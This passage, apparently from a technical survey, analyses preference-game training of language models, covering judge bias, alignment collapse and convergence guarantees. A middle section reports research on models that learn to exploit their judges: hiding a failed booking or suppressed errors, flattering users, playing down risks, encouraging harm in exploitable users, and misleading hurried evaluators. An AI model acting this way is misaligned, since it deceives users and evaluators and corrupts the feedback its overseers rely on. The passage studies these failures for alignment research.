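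Comparing each new reply with one from the original model avoids this. If the original model gives the three replies equally often, a third of the comparisons are still between a and c even when the policy always answers c.

Retraining can also make a reward model's errors worse. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) studies a scalar reward model that developers refit on the policy's outputs in every round. The paper calls a feedback loop *alignment collapse* when the policy exploits the reward model's blind spots and retraining on the resulting replies reinforces the errors.

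They demonstrate this in a toy problem where the policy chooses a point in ten-dimensional space and the true utility peaks at one location. Ordinary training first moved the policy towards the peak and then away from it. Collapse was particularly likely when the reward network was too small to represent the true utility, and a larger network could substantially improve the result. A plausible explanation is that a small network can fit the policy's latest points only by becoming less accurate about others. Although their setting is not self-play, a pairwise judge with too little capacity could fail the same way.

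### A judge that shares the policy's weights

In self-rewarding training, one language model writes the replies and also judges them. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 70B this way for three iterations and report that its judging improved along with its instruction following. Its replies also grew longer, from 1,092 characters after the first iteration to 1,552 and then 2,552, according to the comparison table in the SPPO paper. Its ordinary win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 9.9% to 20.4%, but the table gives no length-controlled figure, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from length.

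When the two roles share weights, δ can change during training. Suppose that learning to write flawed replies also makes the model judge them more favourably, so that δ rises from 0.05 to 0.10 as the share of flawed replies grows from 0% to 100%. That share then goes from 1% to 99% in about 130 steps instead of 184. If training makes the model a better judge, as Yuan and colleagues found overall, δ could shrink instead.

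*LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), a survey, warns that using one model both to write replies and to judge them makes it hard to ensure that the rewards are accurate. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) argues that self-rewarding methods stop improving quickly because they mostly train the replies and neglect the judging. It adds a step in which the model judges its own judgements and trains on the results. With this method, the win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. But the added step uses no outside information, so it would not correct a bias that affects both levels of judgement.

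### What the remedies change

Using past policies as opponents slows the drift but doesn't stop it. In MNPO, from Wu and colleagues, the update averages the opponents' log probabilities as well as the win rates against them. If the opponents are the three most recent versions, weighted equally, a flaw with δ = 0.05 needs about 370 steps to spread from 1% to 99%, twice as many as in ordinary self-play. If they are the current policy and the original model, the flaw settles at 1.1%. The flaw stays small in the second case because the original model keeps a permanent weight in the update. Adding more varied opponents would not have this effect.

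MNPO's benchmark results don't establish whether it reduces exploitation of the judge. After three rounds, it scored 57.3% on AlpacaEval 2.0 with length control, compared with 56.1% for INPO and 56.0% for SPPO. But a policy can improve on a benchmark while also learning its judge's quirks, as SPPO's increasingly long replies suggest.

Using several judges can help more, because it changes δ. In another version of MNPO, each player has its own reward model. Wu and colleagues have no guarantee that this version reaches an equilibrium, but its best model scored 59.6%. In the two-kind model, the players drift together at a rate set by the average of their judges' biases. With biases of 0.05, 0 and −0.02, the average is 0.01, and the flaw takes about 920 steps to spread. Adding judges doesn't change the drift if they all favour long replies equally.

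Correcting the judge's known mistakes removes only those mistakes. Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 pairs to the roughly 30,000 in their reward model's training data, matching good replies with replies that showed the habits they had found. The retrained model's accuracy on test comparisons barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. When they trained a policy on it, the outside benchmark score again rose and then fell, and the policy developed mostly different habits. The two-kind model predicts this if the judge has several flaws. After a flaw with δ = 0.05 is removed, another with δ = 0.02 can still spread, which takes about 460 steps.

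Gauthier and colleagues instead treat training as a *leader–follower* (Stackelberg) game, in which the policy moves first and the reward model then refits to the policy's replies. The policy's full gradient therefore includes a term for how its replies change the reward model. Ordinary training ignores this term. Restoring it lowers the score of replies that the reward model overrates, because human feedback on them would reduce their reward at the next refit. In the two-kind model, this subtracts an estimate of the judge's error from δ.

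The exact correction takes too much computation for a large model, so the paper tests two approximations. One uses the true preferences to measure how much the reward model overrates a reply. The other estimates the overrating from how the reward model's scores changed at the last refit, so it can detect only errors that refitting has already begun to correct.

They tried both with a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy, using a frozen model of the same size in place of human judges. In each of 500 rounds, the policy wrote eight replies and trained on the one with the highest score. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared the final models' answers to 817 questions. Leaving out ties, the version with access to the true preferences beat ordinary training 63% of the time, and the other version beat it 55% of the time, with ties on 374 questions. The first version's lead may come partly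 from having better information when choosing replies. These results only compare trained models, so they don't show whether ordinary training had collapsed.

Some flaws would survive even if people judged every pair correctly. Opening a reply with "Okay" is a problem only when most replies do it. Someone comparing two replies to the same prompt can't see how common the habit is, and may slightly prefer the reply that starts with "Okay". In that case δ is positive under people's own preferences, and training with a perfect judge would also spread the habit.

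Baldo and colleagues tried to make such repetition visible to the reward model by training on conversations in which the policy wrote up to four replies and the reward model saw the earlier ones. The benchmark score still rose and then fell. Their penalty method did catch the habit of opening replies with "Okay", because the model that looks for exploits reads 32 replies to 16 different prompts at a time. The share of replies with that opening grew until the penalty took effect.

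## Does a preference objective reward influencing the judge?

A preference objective rewards influencing the judge whenever influence wins comparisons, because training takes only the verdict from the judge. The judges in the previous section were biased before they read the replies, but a reply can also create the bias that makes it win.

### Three ways to win without a better reply

A verdict depends on what the judge believes about the two replies, what the judge wants, and how the system records the choice. A model can win without a better reply by changing any of these:

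- *Misleading the judge*: the reply makes the judge believe something false about it, such as that a wrong answer is right or that a failed task succeeded.
- *Changing the judge's tastes*: over a longer interaction, the model's replies change what the judge wants, so the judge comes to prefer the kind of reply the model gives.
- *Tampering with the record*: the model interferes with how the system stores or counts verdicts, so the judge's opinion no longer decides the outcome.

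In ordinary preference training, a model can influence the judge mostly by misleading them. Someone who compares two replies to one prompt and moves on has little time to acquire new tastes, and a model that only writes text usually cannot alter the record of their judgments. Changing the judge's tastes becomes possible when the same person talks to a model for many turns, and altering the record becomes possible when the model can run code and use tools. The preference function P(y≻y') depends only on the two replies being compared, so it cannot describe a judge whose verdicts also depend on earlier replies in the conversation.

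### If the verdict defines the truth

Suppose a developer takes the judge's verdict as the definition of a better reply. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The true preference P* is whatever the judge decides after seeing the replies.
2. One policy is better than another if it wins more than half of their comparisons under P*.
3. By influencing the judge, a policy can win more than half of its comparisons with a policy that does not.
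4. The influencing policy is therefore better.

Preference hacking requires the learned preference to differ from the true one. If the two are identical, manipulating the judge does not count as a mistake, and we have no grounds for saying it led to a worse outcome. Munos and colleagues define P* by the preference of a randomly chosen person, which leaves open when that person decides and how much they know.

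Premise 3 is a factual claim, and the evidence for it comes below. Rejecting premise 2 would mean giving up win rates as the standard, and therefore the von Neumann winner too. Premise 1 is the weakest, but anyone who rejects it needs a second preference relation to compare with the verdict, and each kind of influence calls for a different one. For tampering, it is enough to compare the verdict the system stored with what the judge decided. For misleading, the verdict must be compared with what the judge would decide knowing the facts. If the model has changed the judge's tastes, the judge may already know all the facts, and the only person who disagrees with the verdict may be the same judge at another time.

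### Which judge should count instead?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study people whose reward function changes with their beliefs, emotions and preferences. In one example, a recommender system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob values each exposure to conspiracy theories at −100 before he becomes one and +100 afterwards. Three exposures are worth +100 in total if each is scored by his preferences at the time, −300 by his original preferences and +300 by his final ones.

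The table shows how three possible judges would respond to influence in four cases:

| Case | Judge before the influence | Fully informed judge | Judge on later reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model hides a failed task from its user | objects | objects | objects if the failure comes to light |
| Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist | objects | objects if the theories are false | approves |
| A student learns to enjoy a subject they disliked | may object | probably approves | approves |
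| Tastes change in a circle | depends on the starting point | has no single answer | always wants another reply |

Using the judge's preferences from before the influence also preserves whatever was wrong with them. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when developers collected his preferences, the best policy by those preferences would keep him one. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in.

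The fully informed judge deals best with hidden failures, but somebody has to decide what counts as informed. Informing people also means giving them arguments, which can influence them. Carroll and colleagues add that serving a chosen set of preferences can move a person away from those preferences. They adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man most wants to be a poet but would dislike a poet's life.

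Asking people to judge a reply after reflection gives them time to notice a trick, but if the reply has changed their preferences, they may judge it by the new ones. Carroll and colleagues liken standard RLHF to this approach, because people compare replies after reading them.

The case of circular tastes is the hardest. Suppose a person's ranking of replies a, b and c depends on which one they have grown used to:

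| Used to | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| a | b, a, c |
| b | c, b, a |
| c | a, c, b |

Each ranking is consistent, but together they match the rankings of the three annotators from an earlier section, so this person prefers b to a in two of their three states, c to b in two, and a to c in two. If they start out used to a, they initially favour b, but if they start out used to b, they initially favour c. More information doesn't help, because the person can know everything about the replies, including that their tastes will change, and still rank them differently in each state. On later reflection, they reject whatever reply the model has settled on. A model that always gave them what they currently wanted most would keep switching from a to b to c and back to a, and they would approve of every change.

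Carroll and colleagues also propose a cautious rule that allows a policy only if the person would consider it at least as good as the AI doing nothing in every state they could reach. In the circular case only doing nothing passes, because each reply is the person's favourite in one of the three states, and in that state they would object to any move away from it. The paper compares eight definitions of alignment, including this one, and finds that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

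### What a reward function adds

With a scalar reward, it is easy to say that a judge was wrong, because the reply has a true value and the verdict is only evidence of it. Influencing the judge makes that evidence misleading. But a reward function doesn't by itself provide a standard independent of the judge. If developers fit it to verdicts that a model has influenced, it will favour the influence too.

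*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses RLHF when people see only part of what a model did. In one example, an assistant installing software can suppress the error messages. A user who sees no errors may assume nothing went wrong, in which case training favours hiding failures.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* compares the policy that looks best to people, which preference training favors, with the policy that is truly best, assuming that each course of events always looks the same to the judge. It proves that if neither policy is best by the other's standard, the one that looks best must do at least one of two things. It may lead people to overestimate it more than they would the truly best policy, which the paper calls *deceptive inflation*. Or it may sacrifice real value to stop people underestimating it, which the paper calls *overjustification*. For example,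 an assistant overjustifies if it fills its log with details that users would rather not read, to prove that it did the work.

The gap between how good a policy looks and how good it is equals its average overestimate minus its average underestimate. The policy that looks best looks better than the truly best one but is worse, so its gap must be larger. It must therefore have a higher average overestimate, a lower average underestimate, or both.

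Lang and colleagues extend the result to DPO, which has no separate reward model but still converges to the policy that best fits people's judgements. In a preference game, the incentive to influence the judge is at least as direct. Suppose 70% of people who see only the log prefer a reply that hides a failure to one that reports it, but only 20% of people who see everything prefer it. With judges who see only the log, Nash learning would give the reply that hides the failure a signal of 0.7 − 0.5 = +0.2, before anchoring, the same as it would give a better reply that 70% of judges preferred.

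Without a reward, though, we can no longer distinguish inflation from overjustification, because doing so requires a value for each reply. The judge's error on this pair is 50 percentage points, but we can't tell from the two preference functions whether people overrated the reply that hid the failure or underrated the honest one.

One remedy is to model what the judge can see. In four small tests by Lang and colleagues, ordinary reward learning never found the best policy, while a version given an accurate model of how people interpret each log found it in three. Developers would rarely have such a model in practice. Even if they did, people's choices may not reveal what they value. If a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, no number of comparisons can show how people would value the two cases separately.

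### Does a competing reply expose influence?

A judge who reads two replies might notice that they contradict each other and look more closely. Whether this deters influence depends on how often it happens. Suppose a misleading reply beats an honest one 70% of the time when the judge doesn't notice the trick, and always loses when the honest reply exposes it. If exposure happens with probability e, the misleading reply wins 0.7 × (1 − e) of these comparisons, which is more than half if e is below 2/7, or about 29%. Training makes misleading replies more common below that threshold and removes them above it. As with the flaw in the previous section, this holds whatever share of replies already mislead.

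If misleading the judge makes a reply more likely to be preferred, self-play rewards both players for doing it. Two equally misleading replies each win half the time, but a policy that became honest would lose more than half of its comparisons with one that still misled. The game is zero-sum only between the two players, because neither player's payoff includes the harm to the judge.

In ordinary self-play, one reply probably rarely exposes the other's tricks, because both come from the same policy and tend to use the same ones. A debate critic is rewarded for exposing them, which may partly explain why Kenton and colleagues found that debate delayed the hacking of their judge.

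In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to compete for simulated audiences. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% rise in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. These increases occurred even though the models were explicitly instructed to stay truthful. Competition evidently did not remove the advantage of deception, but the figures don't show whether the models would have become less deceptive without it.

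### Evidence from 2024

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. The researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program, and earned more for correct verdicts. The researchers checked these verdicts against answers from people who had no time limit, or against a full set of program tests. The last column shows how often evaluators approved wrong outputs.

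| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Approval of wrong outputs, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing between the two possible answers.

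These results may not reflect ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the effect. In the question task, the code cut the passages so short that in about 87% of examples the model could not have worked out the answer, so it had little chance to learn to answer correctly but could still learn to persuade. When Chandna and colleagues corrected one of the three experiments, they found no evidence that training taught the model to mislead. The original study is better evidence of what a model learns when it cannot do the task than of what it usually learns from RLHF.

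Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They used Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which trains the policy on such ratings without a separate reward model. When a booking tool failed out of the user's sight, the model learned to claim the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users who took a risky step enjoyed it and rated the model's later messages higher, so the model learned to play down the risks. This setting comes closest to changing what the judge wants, though the researchers call it unrealistic.

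In a therapy-like setting, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in users who would reward it, even when they were only 2% of users. It behaved normally with everyone else. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often did not change. Removing problematic conversations from the training data sometimes helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of making them.

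Williams and colleagues expect the same behaviour whatever the training method, because they think the feedback causes it. They got similar results with a different algorithm in early experiments, but did not test a preference game. Their users were language models instructed to reward the harmful behaviour, so the study shows what training on exploitable feedback does, not how common such feedback is. They also point out that paid annotators are harder to target than users, because the model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its reply.

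### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives, people rated the flattering replies as higher in quality and trusted the flattering model more. Training a model on comparisons based on those ratings would teach it to flatter.

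*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found a similar pattern in real use, where conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower the user received thumbs-up ratings more often than average. This is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide, because the ratings covered whole conversations and we don't know how the same users would have rated a different reply.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI systems with human persuaders in four preregistered experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, talked with an AI system or a person trying to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change among people who had chatted about something unrelated.

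Elite debaters, who had prepared in advance and could earn bonuses, shifted opinions by 8.3 points, and AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points more. Coaching the debaters against the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it. The gap disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' message length and writing speed, which cut the checkable claims in each conversation from about 37 to 12.

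The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People also seemed largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, since the share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with the feeling that the other side had lied or made things up. Hearing more claims therefore doesn't by itself make the judge fully informed, as the earlier argument requires.

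The study shows what AI systems can do when someone instructs them to persuade, but it doesn't show that preference training teaches them to do it unprompted. Each conversation also had only one persuader, so the results can't show whether a rival would have exposed the inaccurate claims.

The researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. A developer who collects verdicts straight after a conversation therefore records them when the influence is strongest. Asking the same people again months later would provide a second preference relation for comparison, but too late to guide most training runs.

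## Which policy do the convergence guarantees describe?

None of the convergence theorems for preference games describes the model a developer releases. SPO's theorem covers the average of the policies that training passes through, but developers normally release only one of them. Most of the other theorems cover a table of exact probabilities instead of a neural network. Running a model at a low temperature also changes its policy, even if training was perfect. The theorems also take the preference function as given, so they concern only how well training optimizes for that function, including any errors in it.

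### The average policy and the last one

Swamy and colleagues prove that the average of all the policies in self-play approaches the von Neumann winner. The proof uses *regret*, which is how much better the best fixed policy, chosen in hindsight, would have done against the same opponents. They score a policy as 2P − 1, where P is the probability that its output is preferred to its opponent's, so a policy scores zero against itself in every round. A fixed rival's total score over T rounds is T times its score against the average of the T policies. The regret per round is therefore the best rival's score against the average policy, and it goes to zero under any learning algorithm whose total regret grows more slowly than T.

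This argument implies nothing about the last policy. If the winner gives every reply some probability, the plain self-play update never brings the policy closer to it:

1. The update multiplies each reply's probability by exp(η × its win rate), then divides by a constant Z so that the probabilities add up to one.
2. Such a winner wins exactly half the time against every policy. Averaged over the winner's replies, the log probability under the current policy therefore changes by η/2 − log Z.
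3. Z is the average of exp(η × win rate) over the policy's own replies, whose average win rate is one half. The exponential curves upwards, so Z is at least exp(η/2) and the change is never positive.

The divergence KL(π*, π) from the winner π* to the policy π therefore never falls. In the running example, it starts at 0.14 if the first policy gives each reply a third of the time. With people's preferences and very small steps, the policy then travels round a closed loop:

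| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest share on the loop | 31% | 2% | 10% |
| Highest share on the loop | 81% | 38% | 55% |
| Average over one lap | 57% | 14% | 29% |

The average policy is exactly the von Neumann winner, but the exploitability of the current policy, which started at 0.10, keeps swinging between about 0.02 and 0.12. Larger steps widen the loop because they make the inequality in the third step strict.

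The theoretical version of SPO returns the average policy, which a developer could release by storing every checkpoint and picking one at random for each reply. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes, so a thousand checkpoints would need 14 terabytes, and a server would have to keep them all ready. The practical version of SPO instead returns the policy that does best on validation data. The theorem doesn't cover that choice, and in the example even the best policy on the loop is slightly exploitable. ENPO, by Nan and colleagues, returns either a random mixture of its policies or the one with the smallest duality gap. Finding the policy with the smallest gap requires measuring the gap of each one, which an earlier section showed to be very hard for language models.

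### Getting the last policy to converge

One remedy is to respond to a forecast of the opponent's next policy instead of its current one. Swamy and colleagues mention in a footnote that replacing their update with such an "optimistic" one would make the last policy converge. Chen and colleagues, in their paper on unregularized convergence, analyse a method of this kind called optimistic multiplicative weights update (OMWU). At each step, it forecasts the next policy using win rates against its previous forecast. It then goes back to the policy it had at the start of the step and updates that policy using win rates against the new forecast.

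Chen and colleagues prove that after a burn-in period, the KL divergence from the winner to the policy shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. The proof requires an equilibrium that gives every reply a nonzero probability. Their bound on the burn-in grows with the square of the number of replies and with 1/ε⁶, where ε is the smallest probability in the equilibrium that training approaches. With 100 replies, ε is at most 0.01, so the product of these two factors is at least 10¹⁶. They believe the bound is far from tight, but they also cite a 2024 proof by Cai and colleagues that the last policy can converge arbitrarily slowly under methods like OMWU, even with only two actions. No single rate can therefore hold for every game.

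These results assume that the training program has access to every reply's exact win rate. In practice it gets only the outcomes of the comparisons it samples, which is called bandit feedback. Swamy and colleagues extend their theorem for the average policy to this setting but leave the last policy as an open problem. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) reports that the average policy's gap can shrink as t^(−1/2) after t rounds, whereas the last policy's gap shrinks at best as t^(−1/3) in expectation and t^(−1/4) with high probability. Leaving out constants, these rates reach a gap of 0.01 after 10,000, 1 million and 100 million rounds, respectively.

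The same paper gives an algorithm that restores the t^(−1/2) rate for the last policy if each player can see what the other played. A self-play program generates both replies, so it has this information. But the rate still depends on the number of possible actions, which is extremely large for text.

### What the anchor adds

Anchoring also makes the last policy converge, because the pull towards the reference policy damps the circling. For Nash-MD, Munos and colleagues prove that each update changes the KL divergence from the anchored equilibrium to the policy as follows:

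KL after the update ≤ (1 − ητ) × KL before + 2η²

The bound's first term comes from the anchor and the second from the step size η. If η stays constant, the bound falls quickly at first but levels off at 2η/τ. Chen and colleagues describe Nash-MD's convergence as linear, which matches the early phase. To reach the equilibrium, Munos and colleagues shrink η over time, and the bound after T steps becomes 8/(τ²(T + 1)).

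| Anchoring strength τ | Steps that guarantee a KL divergence of 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8,000 |
| 0.01 | 800,000 |
| 0.008 | 1.25 million |

A divergence of 0.1 allows the policy's win rate against a given rival to differ from the equilibrium policy's by up to 22 percentage points. In their summarisation experiment, Munos and colleagues used τ = 0.008 and trained for 10,000 steps. With these values, the bound on the divergence is 12.5, which is too large to limit any win rate.

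The bound is often pessimistic. In the running example with τ = 0.1, Nash-MD comes within about 0.02 of the anchored equilibrium after five updates, but the theorem guarantees this only after 40,000. More usefully, the bound doesn't depend on the number of replies or on how rare they are. By contrast, Munos and colleagues note that the guarantee for MTPO, a similar method for multi-turn conversations, gets worse as the reference policy's rarest reply gets rarer. For a language model, that reply has a probability close to zero.

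Nash-MD also converges only to the anchored equilibrium, which a rival far from the reference model can still beat. Limiting the margin to 0.1 against a rival that always gives the 50-token summary from the earlier example requires a τ of about 0.002. With that τ, the theorem guarantees a divergence of at most 0.1 from the anchored equilibrium only after 20 million steps.

The theorem's schedule also differs from the one Munos and colleagues used. In the theorem, the weight of the reference policy in the opponent is 2/(t + 2) at step t, so it falls towards zero. In the experiment they kept this weight, β, constant, and the best value, 0.125, equals the theorem's value only at step 14.

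### How many steps does SPO need?

For policies that choose one token at a time, Swamy and colleagues bound the gap of the average policy after T iterations by

8H √(log|A| / T)

where H is the number of tokens in a reply and |A| is the size of the vocabulary. With 500 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, the bound falls below 1 only after about 170 million iterations. On their scale, a duality gap of 1 still allows a rival to win 75% of comparisons. Limiting every rival to 60% would take about 1.1 billion.

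The bound is so weak partly because it treats every token as a separate decision. If the algorithm could update the probability of each complete reply directly, the textbook regret bound for the multiplicative update would guarantee a gap below 1 after about 43,000 iterations. But this update would require the exact win rate of each of the 50,000^500 possible replies.

Swamy and colleagues also prove a faster rate, roughly 1/T, when one policy clearly beats all the others and the others are fairly evenly matched. This bound grows in proportion to the number of policies, so it is useful for a short list of options but not for a language model.

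### Tables and neural networks

SPO's theorem requires the set of available policies to be convex, meaning that it includes every mixture of its members. This may not hold for a network of fixed size. Suppose a small model chooses the opening and the closing of a letter independently. It can always write formal letters, or always write casual ones, but it can't produce an even mixture of those two policies. In that mixture the opening and closing always match, whereas a model that makes each part formal half the time mismatches them in half its letters.

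In *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) study training that adjusts a policy's parameters. Because the payoff is not convex in the parameters, they need further assumptions to guarantee convergence to the equilibrium. The central one is that the gradient is large whenever the policy is far from its best response, which prevents training from stalling at a poor policy. If the anchor is also strong enough, the last policy produced by self-play with policy gradient converges. With exact gradients, the anchored exploitability shrinks by a constant factor per step until it reaches a floor that depends on what the network can represent.

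With sampled comparisons, the proof needs batches that grow during training, because the best response to the policy keeps changing. In the general result for many prompts, reaching an exploitability of ε takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ comparisons, so halving ε requires 16 times as many. The paper leaves open whether the strong anchor is necessary, but in its small experiments with weak anchors, exploitability did not fall steadily.

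Tiapkin and colleagues remove the condition on the anchor by adding a second anchor, a penalty that keeps the policy near a recent copy of itself. Training approximately solves the game with both anchors, updates the copy and repeats. Once the policy stops changing, this penalty is zero, so the limit is still the equilibrium of the original anchored game. The floor and the assumption about the gradient both remain.

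The assumptions behind the convergence guarantees have been verified for tables of scores and for a class of parametrised policies in which every small change in the parameters changes the policy. A large language model probably falls outside that class, because a developer can often change a network's weights without affecting its outputs, for instance by scaling one layer up and the next one down.

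### What happened in tests

Chen and colleagues compared OMWU with five other methods on the small random games described earlier. With policies stored as tables, OMWU's duality gap shrank at a constant rate in every game, as the theorem predicts. OMWU also did best when the policies were neural networks. The anchored methods levelled off at a gap set by their anchor. Three published methods failed to converge despite an extensive search over settings: SPPO, Magnetic Preference Optimization and ONPO, an optimistic method that Yuheng Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2025.

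All three require the program to solve a smaller optimisation problem at each step, and Chen and colleagues allowed 10 gradient steps for it. They suggest that 10 was too few, but these methods already took 3 to 10 times as long as the others. The published theorems assume that the program solves this smaller problem, so the failures don't contradict them, but they do show that the methods can break down when training only approximates the solution.

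The neural version of OMWU is hard to apply to language models because its loss compares replies drawn uniformly from all possible replies, and a uniformly random string of tokens is almost always gibberish.

Tiapkin and colleagues trained a language model, Gemma-3-4B, with a practical method called Nash Prox. It replaces the recent copy with a running average of the policy's parameters, a shortcut that the theorem doesn't cover. A larger Gemma model preferred its replies to those of online IPO 56% of the time and to those of online DPO 53% of the time, with margins of error of 1.7 percentage points. Online DPO narrowly beat online IPO on the language model, even though it had diverged in their synthetic preference game. Convergence in a small game therefore seems to be a poor guide to which model people or judges will prefer. They left Nash-MD out of this experiment because they estimated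 it would take about 1,000 GPU-hours per configuration.

The step sizes used in practice are also much larger than the theoretical ones. For an anchoring strength of 0.0025, the step size η in the ENPO theorem is about 0.005, while Nan and colleagues ran the practical version, DENPO, with η = 133. In the running example, an exact update of that size from an even mixture would multiply the odds of c against a by about 50 million. A network that takes a few gradient steps moves much less, so its path is very different from the theorem's.

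Even so, the step size mattered. When Nan and colleagues multiplied it by eight and cut the anchoring strength to a quarter, INPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 fell from 45.8% to 26.8%, below the starting model's 28.6%. DENPO's rose from 44.3% to 47.9%.

### Training and use

The guarantees also assume that the model samples its replies with the probabilities it has learned. Deployed models often use a lower *temperature*, which makes likely tokens even more likely, and at temperature zero the model always picks the most likely token. Many also use *top-p* sampling, which samples only from the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of p. Others use best-of-n sampling with a reward model.

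Suppose training in the running example has found the von Neumann winner exactly, and the three replies differ in their first token. The table shows how the choice of decoding method changes the policy, with best-of-4 using a Bradley-Terry reward fitted to people's choices:

| Decoding | a | b | c | Best rival's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As trained | 57% | 14% | 29% | 50% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 66% | 9% | 25% | 53% |
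| Temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.9 | 73% | 0% | 27% | 54% |
| Temperature 0.3 | 90% | 1% | 9% | 64% |
| Temperature 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| Best-of-4 | 26% | 0% | 74% | 57% |

If one reply beats all the others, the unanchored winner always gives it, so the temperature makes no difference. A lower temperature helps an anchored policy that already gives the best reply most often, because it removes weaker replies that the anchor kept. But in an earlier example the reference policy almost always answered b, and the anchored policy still answered b 64% of the time, although 90% of people preferred c. At temperature zero the anchored policy would always answer b, and a rival that always answered c would win 90% of comparisons against it instead of 76%.

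Decoding can also affect the training data. Nan and colleagues generated their training replies at temperature 0.7 with top-p 0.9, the third row of the table. With those settings, a policy at the von Neumann winner would never produce b, so training would include no new comparisons involving b.

Finally, the theorems average over the prompts used in training, and users may ask different things. If a model can adapt fully to each prompt, the increase in exploitability is limited for prompts that training included. For example, if no prompt is more than five times as common in use as in training, exploitability is at most five times as high. A model that can't adapt fully may lose its advantage. Suppose one style wins 60% of comparisons on coding questions and 30% on requests for advice. If 80% of the training prompts are about coding, the style wins 54% overall, but if users ask for the two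 equally often, it wins only 45%. The theorems guarantee nothing for kinds of prompt that never came up in training.

### The main theorems

The table lists the policy and convergence rate for each theorem, where T is the number of training steps. The rates for SPPO, Magnetic Preference Optimization and EGPO come from the comparison by Chen and colleagues. All rates omit constants and logarithmic factors.

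| Method | Policy covered | Main assumptions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPO | average of all policies, unanchored game | convex set of policies | gap falls as 1/√T |
| SPPO | average of all policies, unanchored game | exact solution of each step | gap falls as 1/√T |
| Nash-MD | last policy, anchored game | table of probabilities, exact win rates | KL divergence falls as 1/T |
| Magnetic Preference Optimization | last policy, unanchored game | near-exact solution of each anchored game | gap falls as 1/√T |
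| EGPO | last policy, unanchored game | table of probabilities | gap falls as 1/T |
| OMWU | last policy, unanchored game | an equilibrium that gives every reply some probability | KL divergence falls exponentially after a burn-in |
| ENPO | random mixture or best policy, anchored game | finite set of policies that contains the exact updates | average gap falls as 1/√T |
| Self-play policy gradient | last policy, anchored game | large gradients away from the best response, strong anchor | exponential with exact gradients, down to a floor |
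| The same with a second anchor | last policy, anchored game | large gradients away from the best response | exploitability of ε after about 1/ε² steps with many prompts, down to a floor |
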